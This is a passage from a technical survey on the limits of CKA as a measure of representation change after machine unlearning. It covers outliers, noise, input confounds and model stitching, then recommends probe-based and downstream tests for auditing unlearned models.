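The fine-tuning row is the closest to unlearning, since all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and were then trained a little more. They did about equally well on ordinary test data, but their accuracy on HANS ranged from zero to nearly 60%. CKA tracked those differences less well than the other two measures, and the gap was statistically significant in most layers. In the rows for antonyms, numbers and corrupted images, no measure was much use.

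#### Matching the score without the information

CKA can be close to its maximum even when the features lack something that a task needs. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) started from random noise and adjusted it to maximize its similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. In one dataset, the monkeys had to attend to either the color or the motion of moving dots. Even with CKA near its maximum, a linear classifier was less accurate at identifying which of the two mattered on a given trial from the artificial data than from the real recordings. This shows that such a loss is possible when someone optimizes the score directly, but it doesn't show what usually happens.

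On the same recordings, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes score guaranteed a high CKA, but not the reverse. A high Procrustes score is therefore stronger evidence of similarity than a high CKA, and an auditor who already has both sets of features can compute it without running either model again.

Variance is also a poor guide to what the rest of a network uses. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) fed the features of one image classifier into the later layers of another through a linear layer, a technique called model stitching. They limited the linear layer to 4, 8 or 16 directions. Choosing those directions to reproduce the most variance gave clearly lower accuracy than training them for the task.

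### Minor components in unlearned language models

On the evidence so far, CKA detects changes in minor components poorly. Whether this matters for unlearning depends on which components unlearning changes. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, measured this in Llama-3.1-8B. They computed the principal components of the model's features on the forget set, then measured how far unlearning moved the features along each one and how much of that movement relearning reversed.

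Gradient ascent moved the features mostly along the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. The minor components moved little, and relearning reversed a smaller share. Other unlearning losses gave the same pattern. In a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive that $T$ steps of relearning reverse a share of about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

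of the movement along component $k$, where $\sigma_k^2$ is the component's variance and $c$ is a constant. Suppose that one component has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90% of the movement along the larger one, it has reversed only about 2% along the smaller.

They used this to make forgetting more durable. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the mean and top components from the features before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the change into the minor components. They tested it on questions about cyberattacks from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, relearning on 80% of the forget set and testing on the other 20%. The original model scored 57.6%.

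| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong baseline | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| Baseline with MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |
| Same, but removing middle components instead | 19.6% | 36.9% | 65.1% |
| Same, but removing random directions instead | 19.9% | 37.6% | 65.2% |

The last two rows are controls. Removing arbitrary directions did not help, so the benefit came from avoiding the dominant ones.

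The implications for CKA are inferences. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the directions that CKA weights most, which helps CKA detect it. But relearning restores those directions first, so CKA with the original model could return almost to 1 while the minor components remain altered. A method like MCU could leave CKA high from the start. In the invented layer with 768 components, removing all but the top 31 would still give a score of 0.99. An auditor who took low CKA as a sign of thorough forgetting would then rank the more durable method below the fragile one.

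Two details complicate this. Part of the movement that Xiao and colleagues measured may be a shift shared by all inputs, which CKA's centering removes. Also, the movement along minor components may be small only in absolute terms. In their theory, squared movement along a component grows in proportion to the component's variance. If that holds for minor components too, each one moves about as much relative to its own spread as a dominant component does, and a linear probe that relies on a minor component could suffer just as much.

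No direct evidence yet shows that this kind of hidden damage is common in unlearned language models. MCU barely lowered MMLU scores, so a model can lose a good deal in its minor components without losing general knowledge. It is unclear whether narrower abilities suffer.

### Inputs that resemble each other

Two photographs of a ship on blue water have similar pixels, and almost any network will produce similar features for them in its early layers. Similarity already present in the pixels therefore raises the CKA between any two networks, and a larger sample does not remove this effect.

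In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) added heavy random noise to every weight of a ResNet-18, twice, to get two different random networks. The CKA between their first layers was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a pretrained ResNet-18 and a version of it fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which should have much more in common. Both comparisons used only 20 images, so small-sample inflation probably contributed to both scores.

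Their correction subtracts the part of each Gram matrix that the inputs alone can explain. Let $K_0$ be the Gram matrix of the raw inputs. For a model with Gram matrix $K$, the corrected matrix is

$$K'=K-\hat\alpha K_0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K_0,K\rangle}{\langle K_0,K_0\rangle},$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the regression coefficient that makes $K'$ as small as possible. The subtraction can produce negative eigenvalues, which a Gram matrix cannot have, so Cui and colleagues drop those and rescale the rest. They then compute CKA as usual. The corrected score still ignores rotation and uniform scaling. It was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the related ones, which puts the pairs in the right order.

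Suppose two centered Gram matrices each equal $K_0$ plus a separate part one third as large as $K_0$, and these parts are unrelated to $K_0$ and to each other. CKA is then $1/(1+1/9)$, or 0.9, even though the networks share only the inputs.

The correction helped a great deal in some tests and hardly at all in others:

| Test | CKA | Corrected CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of related network pairs that stand out from random pairs, averaged over blocks | 0.24 | 0.50 |
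| Share of cases that correctly show which of two noisy copies is closer to the original, across 19 kinds of image corruption | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Correlation with how similar the new data are to the old, images | 0.675 | 0.751 |
| The same, text in four languages | −0.231 | 0.717 |
| Correlation with differences in accuracy on corrupted images | 0.139 | 0.145 |

Cui and colleagues' result for text is the most relevant to unlearning. They fine-tuned a multilingual model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and computed its CKA with the pretrained model on text in the same language. The scores for Russian were surprisingly high because the comparison used different inputs for each language. An auditor who compares forget-set and retain-set scores also changes the inputs, so some of the difference may come from the inputs rather than the unlearning.

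The correction is less useful for judging downstream quality, because it barely improved CKA's link with accuracy. It helped mainly in early layers, whereas audits of unlearning depend mostly on the last layer. In the last four blocks, neither corrected nor ordinary CKA could distinguish related networks from random ones. Cui and colleagues expect ordinary CKA to lead to similar conclusions when all comparisons use a single dataset, but they did not test unlearned models.

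### Small changes that break the layers after them

A network's later layers use particular directions in the features to identify each class. If the features move slightly in a direction that those layers weight heavily, the network's answers can change completely even though the overall geometry of the features barely changes.

Kalb and Beyerer (2022), in *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation*, found a case of this in continual learning, where a network tends to forget old classes by accident as it learns new ones. Their networks, which label every pixel of an image, first learned 15 kinds of object and then 5 more. In the second stage, the labels marked any old object as background. Two of the training methods, EWC and MAS, penalize changes to weights that were important in the first stage.

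To locate the damage, Kalb and Beyerer used a strict form of model stitching. They fed the updated network's features at one layer into the next layer of the old network, with no trained layer in between. If the old network still labeled the old objects correctly, its later layers could still use those features.

With EWC and MAS, the stitched network kept about 90% of its original score throughout the encoder, but the score dropped sharply at the third layer of the decoder, which turns the encoder's features into pixel labels. The old network could still recognize people and bicycles from the updated features at the second decoder layer, but at the third it labeled them as background. CKA between the same two networks fell much less there, and Kalb and Beyerer conclude that minor changes in the activations severely affected what the network did.

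Some information about the old classes remained. Switching to a training loss that allows for old objects among the pixels marked as background raised the score on the old classes from 28.1% to 48.2% for EWC and from 30.6% to 45.8% for MAS. A network trained on all classes at once scored 55.7%. With MAS, the sharp drop in the decoder also disappeared. Someone who reuses the encoder with a new head may therefore lose much less than the stitched score suggests.

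The strict form of stitching, which has no trained layer, is also more likely to disagree with CKA, because rotating the features would ruin the stitched network but leave CKA at 1. Kalb and Beyerer left out the trained layer because the second network started from the first one's weights and the features were already very similar. The same is true of an unlearned model and its original. Unlearning by relabeling also resembles their experiment, since it deliberately trains a network to label old classes as something else, but their study did not test unlearning. LLaVA, which learned to refuse harmful image requests while its CKA on images stayed at 0.95, may be an example from unlearning.

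*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) also reports that a version of CKA can deviate significantly from stitching results on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) notes that CKA is symmetric. It gives the same number whichever model comes first, so it cannot indicate which model has better features. With stitching, model A's features may work in model B even when B's features do not work in A.

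### A defense of CKA

Much of this criticism concerns something CKA was not designed to do. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) shows that linear CKA does measure agreement on tasks, but as an average over a very broad range of them.

Let $z$ be a task, written as a list of target values with one entry per input. With a penalty on large weights, the best linear readout of $z$ from the first model's features is proportional to $Kz$, and from the second model's features to $Lz$. The dot product of the two readouts measures how well they agree. Averaged over random tasks whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it is

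$$\mathbb E[(Kz)\cdot(Lz)]=\mathbb E[z^\top KLz]=\mathrm{tr}(KL)=\langle K,L\rangle.$$

CKA is the inner product of the two models' centered Gram matrices, divided by the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms. A high CKA means that the two models would support similar readouts on average.

The same derivation shows why CKA can miss the loss of a single task. Suppose unlearning deletes component $k$, and a task's targets follow exactly that component. The readout from the original model is $\lambda_k$ times the target, and the readout from the unlearned model is zero, so the two do not agree at all on this task, however high CKA is. A user of the encoder usually cares about a handful of tasks, not the average over every possible labeling of the images. Harvey and colleagues also give a formula for averaging over a chosen set of tasks, but an auditor who has labels for those tasks can train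 probes on them instead.

Another defense of CKA is that the alternatives have weaknesses too. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 similarity measures on six tests, using 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. No measure was best in every case. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for images and 11th for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbors in both models, ranked first for images.

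The table compares CKA with Procrustes in two of the published examples, BERT on film reviews and ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The middle three tests check whether a measure can tell apart groups of models that were trained with different labels, shortcuts, or image and text alterations. In every row, 1 is a perfect score.

| Test | BERT: CKA | BERT: Procrustes | ResNet-18: CKA | ResNet-18: Procrustes |
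|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.14 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Tracks differences in predicted probabilities | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Correct or random training labels | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Reliance on a planted shortcut | 0.38 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Amount of altered training data | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Tracks distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.55 |

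In the ReSi tests, CKA did at least as well as Procrustes in all six tests on ResNet-18 and in four of the six on BERT. The advantage of Procrustes in the deletion experiment therefore does not make it the better measure in general. It is still useful as a second measure when low-variance information may have been lost, because none of the ReSi tests isolates that kind of loss.

ReSi does not include unlearned models either, and its accuracy test uses each model's own task. Even on that task, the measure that ranked first for language had a correlation of −0.06 with differences in accuracy between BERT models. Replacing CKA with another similarity score would not fix this, since the highest correlation among the 24 measures in that test was 0.35.

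## When CKA falls but the features still work

CKA can also exaggerate the damage from unlearning. If the representations of some inputs move far from the others, or if unlearning adds strong noise in directions that no task uses, the score can fall toward zero while a linear probe stays as accurate as before.

### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with two identical copies of a model's features. In one copy, they shift some of the inputs by a distance $c$, all in the same direction, and leave the rest in place. Their theorem gives the CKA between the two copies as $c$ grows without limit. In a form that appears in their proof, it is

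$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\rho(1-\rho)\lVert m_1-m_2\rVert^2}{V}\,\sqrt{d_X}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of inputs that stay in place, $m_1$ is the average of the original features over those inputs, and $m_2$ is the average over the inputs that move. $V$ is the total variance of the original features, and $d_X$ is the effective number of directions they spread over.

The shift gives the second copy a component that depends only on whether an input moved. As $c$ grows, this component accounts for nearly all the variance, so CKA ends up measuring how well the original features separated the same two groups. If only one of $n$ inputs moves, and its features had a typical length, the limit is $\sqrt{d_X}/(n-1)$. With 10,000 inputs and ten effective directions, that is about 0.0003. But if the features form ten tight, evenly spaced classes of equal size, moving one whole class away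 leaves CKA at no less than a third.

Davari and colleagues also prove that such a shift can be harmless. If a flat boundary separates the two groups, a shift parallel to the boundary keeps the nearest points on each side at the same distance from it, so the same linear classifier works on both the original and shifted copies. The shift would not change the output of the network's next layer if that layer's weights were at right angles to the shift.

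#### A worked example

Take 1,000 photographs, 250 of each kind from the earlier example, with features (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). An engineer adds a third feature, which is $c$ for one photograph and zero for all the others. The feature form of CKA then gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{82{,}000{,}000+10c^2}{9{,}055\,\sqrt{82{,}000{,}000+20c^2+0.998\,c^4}}.$$

The last column of the table shows what happens if 100 photographs, 25 of each kind, get the value $c$ instead of one.

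| $c$ | CKA, one photograph moved | CKA, 100 photographs moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.71 |
| 30 | 0.995 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The first two features never change, so linear probes that distinguish animals from vehicles and day from night are still 100% accurate in every row.

A single outlier has to be extreme to have this effect. It dominates once its squared distance exceeds 9,000, the sum of the first feature's squared values over all 1,000 photographs. This takes a distance of about 95, or 30 times the typical length of a feature vector. When a tenth of the photographs move together, a distance of 10 is enough.

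#### The same effect in trained networks

Davari and colleagues repeated the test on a nine-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, using its features for 10,000 images. They moved the features of one class in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA soon fell close to zero, although the same linear classifier could still label more than 90% of the images correctly from either the original or the moved features. Moving the features of one image also drove CKA toward zero, but only when they were moved much farther.

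They then trained networks to match both a CKA map of their choosing and the original network's outputs. A CKA map lists the CKA between every pair of layers in one network.

| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% |
| First and last layers as similar as possible | 85.4% |
| All layers as similar as possible | 85.5% |
| All layers as different as possible | 85.4% |
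| Pictures, such as a Christmas tree and a goblin | 85.3–85.7% |

The first three altered networks also averaged between 65.5% and 66.0% accuracy on corrupted images, about the same as the original's 66.0%. A vision transformer lost more accuracy when its layers had to differ, falling from 88.7% to 85.2%. In the network whose layers all had to be similar, Davari and colleagues found that the representations of a group of images from one class had moved far away from the rest, although the training loss didn't require that particular solution.

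These scores compare layers within one network, whereas an audit of unlearning compares two networks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also doesn't show whether the altered features would still work for another task. The experiment does show that a network's CKA scores can be changed almost arbitrarily while its predictions stay nearly the same.

### Why unlearning can cause such shifts

Some unlearning methods deliberately move the forget set away from everything else. For image classifiers, *WSS-CL* (2025) uses a loss that pulls altered versions of each forget-set image together and pushes them away from retain-set images. For language models, RMU trains the features of forget-set text toward a random vector of a chosen length. RMU also keeps the features of retain-set text close to the original model's, as *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains.

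If an auditor computes CKA on both sets together, this movement can decide the score. Suppose that a method shifts every forget-set input by the same vector, at right angles to the existing features, and that the forget set's average features were the same as everyone else's. Let $f$ be the forget set's share of the comparison inputs, and $r$ the length of the shift divided by the typical length of a feature vector. Then

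$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+d_X\,s^2}},\qquad s=f(1-f)\,r^2.$$

If the features have ten effective directions and unlearning shifts the forget-set features by five times the typical length, CKA is 0.14 when the forget set makes up a tenth of the inputs and 0.79 when it makes up a hundredth. The model is the same in both cases, and its features for the retain set have not changed.

The low score is not evidence of forgetting either, because a class that sits in its own cluster, far from the others, may be easier for a probe to recognize than before. RMU shifts the forget set and also removes differences within it by drawing all of that text toward one point. Those inputs lose information, but we can infer little from that loss about how the model represents anything else.

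### Probes and CKA after learning a new task

Research on continual learning has compared CKA and probes directly. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, argue that a network's accuracy on an old task is a poor measure of what its features have lost, because the features may have changed in a way that a new head could easily undo. They therefore train linear probes on the old task's data before and after the network learns the new task, and measure the drop in probe accuracy, which they call representation forgetting.

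A new probe trained on a network's features can be much more accurate than the network itself. A ResNet-18 learned CIFAR-100 as ten tasks of ten classes each. By the end, its accuracy on the first task had fallen from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a new probe on its final features scored 64.8%.

The comparison with CKA used networks trained on CIFAR-10 split into two tasks. Training a ResNet on the second task lowered its accuracy on the first from 85% to 64%. The table shows how well probes at different depths classified the first task's images.

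| Network and block | Probe before | Probe after | Change in points | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 0 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 | 0.97 |
| ResNet, block 1 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 | 0.93 |
| ResNet, block 3 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 | 0.78 |
| ResNet, block 4 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 | 0.31 |
| ResNet, block 5 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 | 0.22 |
| VGG, block 3 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.1 | 0.66 |

From block 3 to block 4 of the ResNet, CKA fell from 0.78 to 0.31, but the probe's loss was the same. At the last block, the ResNet's CKA was only 0.22, yet it lost slightly less than VGG, another image network, did with a CKA of 0.66. Someone who judged by CKA alone would have concluded that the ResNet's top layers had forgotten most of the first task.

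Davari, Asadi and colleagues also argue that CKA doesn't distinguish improvement from harm, because it falls whether learning a second task makes features better or worse for the first. The first two rows fit this argument, though gains of about one point may be due to chance.

The CKA scores come from an earlier study by Ramasesh and colleagues that used the same network designs and training procedure, so the two columns describe different training runs. A difference between runs is unlikely to explain a CKA of 0.31 alongside a loss of one point, but it makes the finer comparisons less certain.

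The probe was trained on the first task's full training data, so some of its accuracy may reflect general features rather than information the network retained about that task. This would be a bigger problem for a test of forgetting than for someone who only wants to reuse the encoder.

### Noise that no task uses

*Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2025) shows that noise can lower CKA between two models with the same useful features. Suppose the first model's features occupy $k$ directions and have the Gram matrix $K$. The second model has the same features, possibly rotated, plus $m$ features of pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Its Gram matrix is $K+\sigma^2ZZ^\top$, where $Z$ is the noise before scaling.

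When there are many noise features, the dot product of two different inputs' noise is small compared with the dot product of one input's noise with itself. $ZZ^\top$ is therefore close to $m$ times the identity matrix, and for $n$ inputs

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{\lVert K\rVert_F^2+\sigma^2m\,\mathrm{tr}(K)}{\lVert K\rVert_F\,\lVert K+\sigma^2mI\rVert_F}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K)}{\sqrt n\,\lVert K\rVert_F}\le\sqrt{\frac kn}$$

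as $\sigma$ grows. With ten useful directions and 10,000 inputs, the limit is at most 0.03. A linear map from the noisy features to the clean ones still fits perfectly, because it can give the noise features a weight of zero. The reverse map, from clean to noisy, explains almost none of the variance.

However, the noise has to be strong to lower CKA much. Suppose the useful features are spread evenly over $k$ directions and the noise is spread evenly over $m$ others, with $t$ times as much total variance. CKA in a large sample is then $1/\sqrt{1+t^2k/m}$. With ten useful directions and 502 noisy ones, which together make up the 512 features of a ResNet-18, noise with the same total variance as the useful features lowers CKA only to 0.99. Lowering it to 0.5 takes 12 times as much noise variance. Noise with the same total variance as the useful features lowers CKA to 0.71 if it is concentrated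 in only ten directions.

Such noise can harm some uses. A probe trained on little data may fit the noise, and k-NN has no learned weights to filter it out.

k-NN accuracy can also stay the same while CKA falls. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out that two models can agree on the order of all distances between inputs, and therefore on every input's nearest neighbors, but differ in how large those distances are. For example, if a single feature takes the values 0, 1, 10 and 12 for four inputs in one model and 0, 1, 4 and 6 in another, the order of the six distances is the same, but CKA is 0.965.

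### When feature similarity is the training target

Qian and Pehlevan discovered the noise problem because they wanted to train networks that solve a task in a new way. Penalizing a network's CKA similarity to an earlier one does not ensure this, because the network can keep the old solution in a few directions and fill the rest with irrelevant activity, which can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero. They instead penalized how well a linear map could predict the earlier network's activity from the new one's, a measure that irrelevant activity does not lower.

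An unlearning method that minimized CKA with the original model could lower the score in the same way. It would look thorough even though a linear probe could still recover all the information it was meant to remove. Optimizing for high CKA can be similarly misleading, as Cloos and colleagues found when they optimized noise to match brain recordings.

Published methods come close to this without using CKA as the loss. EC, from Lee and colleagues, trains the model to shift its forget-set features, which lowers CKA and so improves the method's ranking.

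POUR-D links training and evaluation more closely. It trains the encoder on forget-set images to reproduce the original features with the forgotten class's direction removed, minimizing the squared distance to that target. Le and colleagues prove that as this distance shrinks to zero, CKA with the target converges to 1. As training succeeds, the model's CKA with the original on those images therefore approaches a value already determined by the choice of target. This CKA is part of the RUS score used to rank the method, so a high score partly shows that training converged. Checking whether the target was a good one requires a test that wasn't used to choose it, such as accuracy on an unrelated task.

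### Do these cases arise in practice?

Ordinary training may never produce such extreme changes. Davari and colleagues partly accept this objection. They write that many applications may not encounter some of the transformations they studied, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on earlier work that used CKA. They are more worried about models whose training history is unknown, such as publicly available pretrained models.

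The reply is reasonable for a single outlier in a small image classifier, because the outlier has to be so far away. It is weaker for large networks. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found extreme outliers in networks that had undergone only normal training. In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a small group of images had positions along the top principal component that were orders of magnitude larger than the median. In one training run these images had blue backgrounds, and in another they had white backgrounds.

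These images account for the blocks of nearly identical layers in very wide or deep networks. Removing the 10% of images with the largest positions eliminated the block in all three runs examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. An auditor who compared an unlearned network of this kind with a retrained one could get a low CKA mainly because the two respond to different background colors. Smaller networks trained on the same data did not have these outliers, and pretraining or varying the colors of the training images reduced the effect.

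The reply is weakest for methods designed to shift the forget set's features. Even then, the size of the effect depends on how far the features move, which the unlearning loss alone does not determine. Unlearned models can have low CKA and still have useful features. For example, SCRUB's encoder classified birds better than the original did, despite a CKA of 0.53. But we can't tell from that score whether outliers, a common shift, stretched features or something else lowered it.

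### Checks for a misleading low score

Auditors can tell these explanations apart by recomputing the score in a few ways. The table shows the results of these checks on the 1,000 photographs, with a forget set of 100, 25 of each kind. In the first row, the outlier belongs to the forget set. For each of the original model's two principal components, $R^2$ is the share of variance that a linear map from the new features explains.

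| Change | CKA | Without the farthest 1% | Forget set only | Retain set only | $R^2$ for each component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph moved by 300 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Whole forget set moved by 30 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Second feature multiplied by 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 and 1 |
| Second feature deleted | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 and 0 |

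To check whether outliers caused the drop in CKA, an auditor can rank the inputs by their distance from the average in each model, remove the farthest 1% and then 10% from both feature matrices, and recompute CKA. If the score jumps, a few inputs were responsible, and the auditor should identify them. If they are mostly forget-set inputs, the change may be the intended effect of unlearning.

Measures based on the order of distances are another way to limit the influence of outliers. Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, moved 2% of the inputs in random directions, both in artificial data and in 10,000 CIFAR-10 features from a vision transformer. CKA eventually fell to nearly zero. Their Triplet Similarity Index measures how often two models agree on which of two inputs is closer to a third. It is about 0.5 for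 unrelated features, and it cannot fall below 0.94 when 20 of 1,000 inputs move and the rest do not. About 18,500 random triplets are enough to estimate it within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But if the forget set is 2% of the comparison inputs, this robustness would hide a complete change in how the model represents it.

If CKA is low on the forget and retain sets combined, the auditor can recompute it on each set separately. High separate scores suggest that all the inputs in one set have shifted in the same way. The auditor then has to check whether the shift merged classes that used to be separate. CKA is low on the combined sets in either case, but a classifier trained to distinguish forgotten classes from retained ones can test this.

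Only a linear map from the unlearned model's features to the original model's features shows whether the original information is still available. Least squares can fit this map on half of the inputs, with $R^2$ measured on the other half. The fit needs many more inputs than features, because with too few inputs a linear map can match any two sets of features on the data used to fit it.

A single $R^2$ for all the features would give most weight to high-variance directions, much as CKA does. Deleting the day-and-night feature would still leave an overall $R^2$ of 0.9. Reporting $R^2$ for each principal component avoids this problem, and it is the only check in the table that clearly reveals the deletion.

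Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, propose a stricter version. They choose the linear map $T$ from the new features $h'$ to the old features $h$ that minimizes the largest error on any single input, and use that error as the measure of change. If the error is small, $h\approx Th'$ for every input, so any linear probe $C$ on the old features has a counterpart $CT$ on the new ones that gives nearly the same outputs. One badly fitted input can determine this worst-case measure, so it too should be computed with and without the outliers.

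## Testing downstream quality directly and reporting CKA beside it

An auditor has to test an unlearned model on other tasks to find out whether it still does them well. The auditor should also run the same tests on the original model and, if possible, on a retrained one, because an accuracy of 78% on flowers is hard to interpret without knowing that the original reached 84%.

| Test | Procedure | Compute | Blind spot |
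|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier for each of several unrelated tasks | One pass over the images, then a short training run | With many labels, a probe can use directions too faint for someone with few labels |
| k-NN accuracy | Freeze the encoder and classify each test image by its nearest labeled neighbors | One pass, no training | Stretching a feature can change the score without removing information |
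| Short fine-tuning | Train a copy of the whole model briefly on a new task | Many passes, repeated for several learning rates | The training can repair the damage |
| Benchmark suite | Give a language model several standard tests | Thousands of questions per model | It measures answers, not what the features contain |

An auditor needs several probe tasks because a model can lose accuracy on only one of them. When the forgotten ImageNet classes resembled birds, the retrained model kept its accuracy on Office-Home but lost almost half its accuracy on CUB. The auditor should use validation images to choose the penalty on large weights separately for each model, because a fixed penalty can make harmless stretching of the features look like damage. Repeating the probe with five or ten labeled images per class shows whether the features are still useful when labeled data is scarce.

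k-NN accuracy is informative only if the original model does well. Lee and colleagues left it out of their CIFAR-100 experiment because even the original model's accuracy on the other datasets was below about 5%, close to chance. No unlearning method could have lowered it much.

Fine-tuning is the most realistic test for people who plan to retrain the whole model. All models should train on the same data for the same number of steps, each with the learning rate that works best for it, chosen from the same short list. Accuracy should be recorded throughout the run, since two models can reach the same final accuracy even though one needed ten times as many examples to get there.

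For language models, a test suite should include questions that require written answers as well as multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, because a model can pick the right letter and still write gibberish. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a score near 65% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. For a single subject with 100 questions, the standard error is almost 5 points, so a change of a few points in one subject may be noise. Some losses may also be intended, since a model that has unlearned how to carry out cyberattacks may reasonably do worse on MMLU's computer security questions.

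### The deployed head and a new head

A probe measures how well a new head performs on the features, but a deployed classifier keeps its own head, and the two heads can give very different results. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues used NegGrad+ to unlearn a CIFAR-100 class.

| Model and head | Retained classes | Forgotten class |
|---|---|---|
| Original, own head | 74.6% | 74.4% |
| Original, new head | 74.5% | 75.0% |
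| Unlearned, own head | 69.9% | 0.0% |
| Unlearned, new head | 72.6% | 67.2% |

With its own head, the unlearned model lost 4.7 points on the retained classes. A new head reduced the loss to about two points, so more than half of it came from a mismatch between the features and the old head. Someone who reused the encoder with a new head would see only the smaller loss, but users of the classifier would see all of it. The new head also correctly classified two thirds of the images from a class that the deployed model never predicted. An audit should therefore report the unlearned model's accuracy on both the retained classes and this class, with each head.

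### Testing whether forgotten information remains

Finding out whether the model has forgotten anything takes separate tests, and most of them need a retrained model for comparison.

#### Probes and class centers

The probe score to aim for depends on how the auditor trains the probe. Four studies probed a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class. The probe recognized 77% of that class in Gao and colleagues' study, 65% in Seo, Kim and Han's *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024), 45% in Yong and colleagues' study, and no more than 41% in Jeon, Jeung and colleagues' *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning* (2026), which trained the probe on only 2% of the data. An unlearned model that scored 60% would look successful by the first two standards but not by the last two.

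Gao and colleagues also used a simpler classifier, which assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to its own. The table shows the results of both tests on a single forgotten CIFAR-100 class.

| Model | Own head | Linear probe | Nearest class center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.4% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Retrained | 0.0% | 85.2% | 70.4% |
| Random labeling | 0.0% | 79.0% | 87.2% |
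| SCRUB | 0.2% | 72.4% | 72.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0% | 67.2% | 41.4% |

Random labeling left less information than retraining did when measured by the probe, but much more when measured by the class centers. One CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so the six-point gap on the probe could be chance, but the 17-point gap on the class centers is harder to attribute to chance. Random labeling probably left the forgotten images in a tight cluster, which makes their average a good guide to the class.

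Gao and colleagues tracked the same tests during random labeling on CIFAR-10 airplanes. Forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while results on the two feature tests hardly changed throughout the run.

Their proposed remedy sets each class's head weights to that class's average features. It brought the probe's forget accuracy well below the retrained model's in 19 of 30 cases (five methods in six settings), though they describe this effect as consistent. Six of the 19 cases used UNSIR. With random labeling on one CIFAR-10 class, the model itself still classified 80.7% of the forget examples correctly after the remedy.

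A low probe score on the forgotten class can also come from general damage to the representation. Seo and colleagues tested a method that retrains the last few layers from scratch, using only a small part of the retain set. On TinyImageNet, its probe accuracy on the forgotten class was 12.8%, compared with 24.0% for the retrained model, but its probe accuracy on the retained classes was also much lower, at 19.1% compared with 58.0%.

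*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) adds a test called prototype recovery, which models an attacker with few examples. The test averages the features of a few images from the forgotten class, then checks whether other images of the class lie closest to that average. The study uses CKA only to find the layers that unlearning changed most, and uses the probe and prototype recovery to test what can be recovered.

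#### The Information Difference Index

The Information Difference Index (IDI) measures how well a model's inner layers distinguish forget-set images from the rest. Let $Y$ be 1 for a forget-set image and 0 for any other, and let $I(Z_\ell;Y)$ be the mutual information between $Y$ and the features at layer $\ell$, which is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about $Y$. With superscripts $o$, $u$ and $r$ for the original, unlearned and retrained models,

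$$\mathrm{IDI}=\frac{\sum_\ell\bigl[I(Z^u_\ell;Y)-I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\bigr]}{\sum_\ell\bigl[I(Z^o_\ell;Y)-I(Z^r_\ell;Y)\bigr]}.$$

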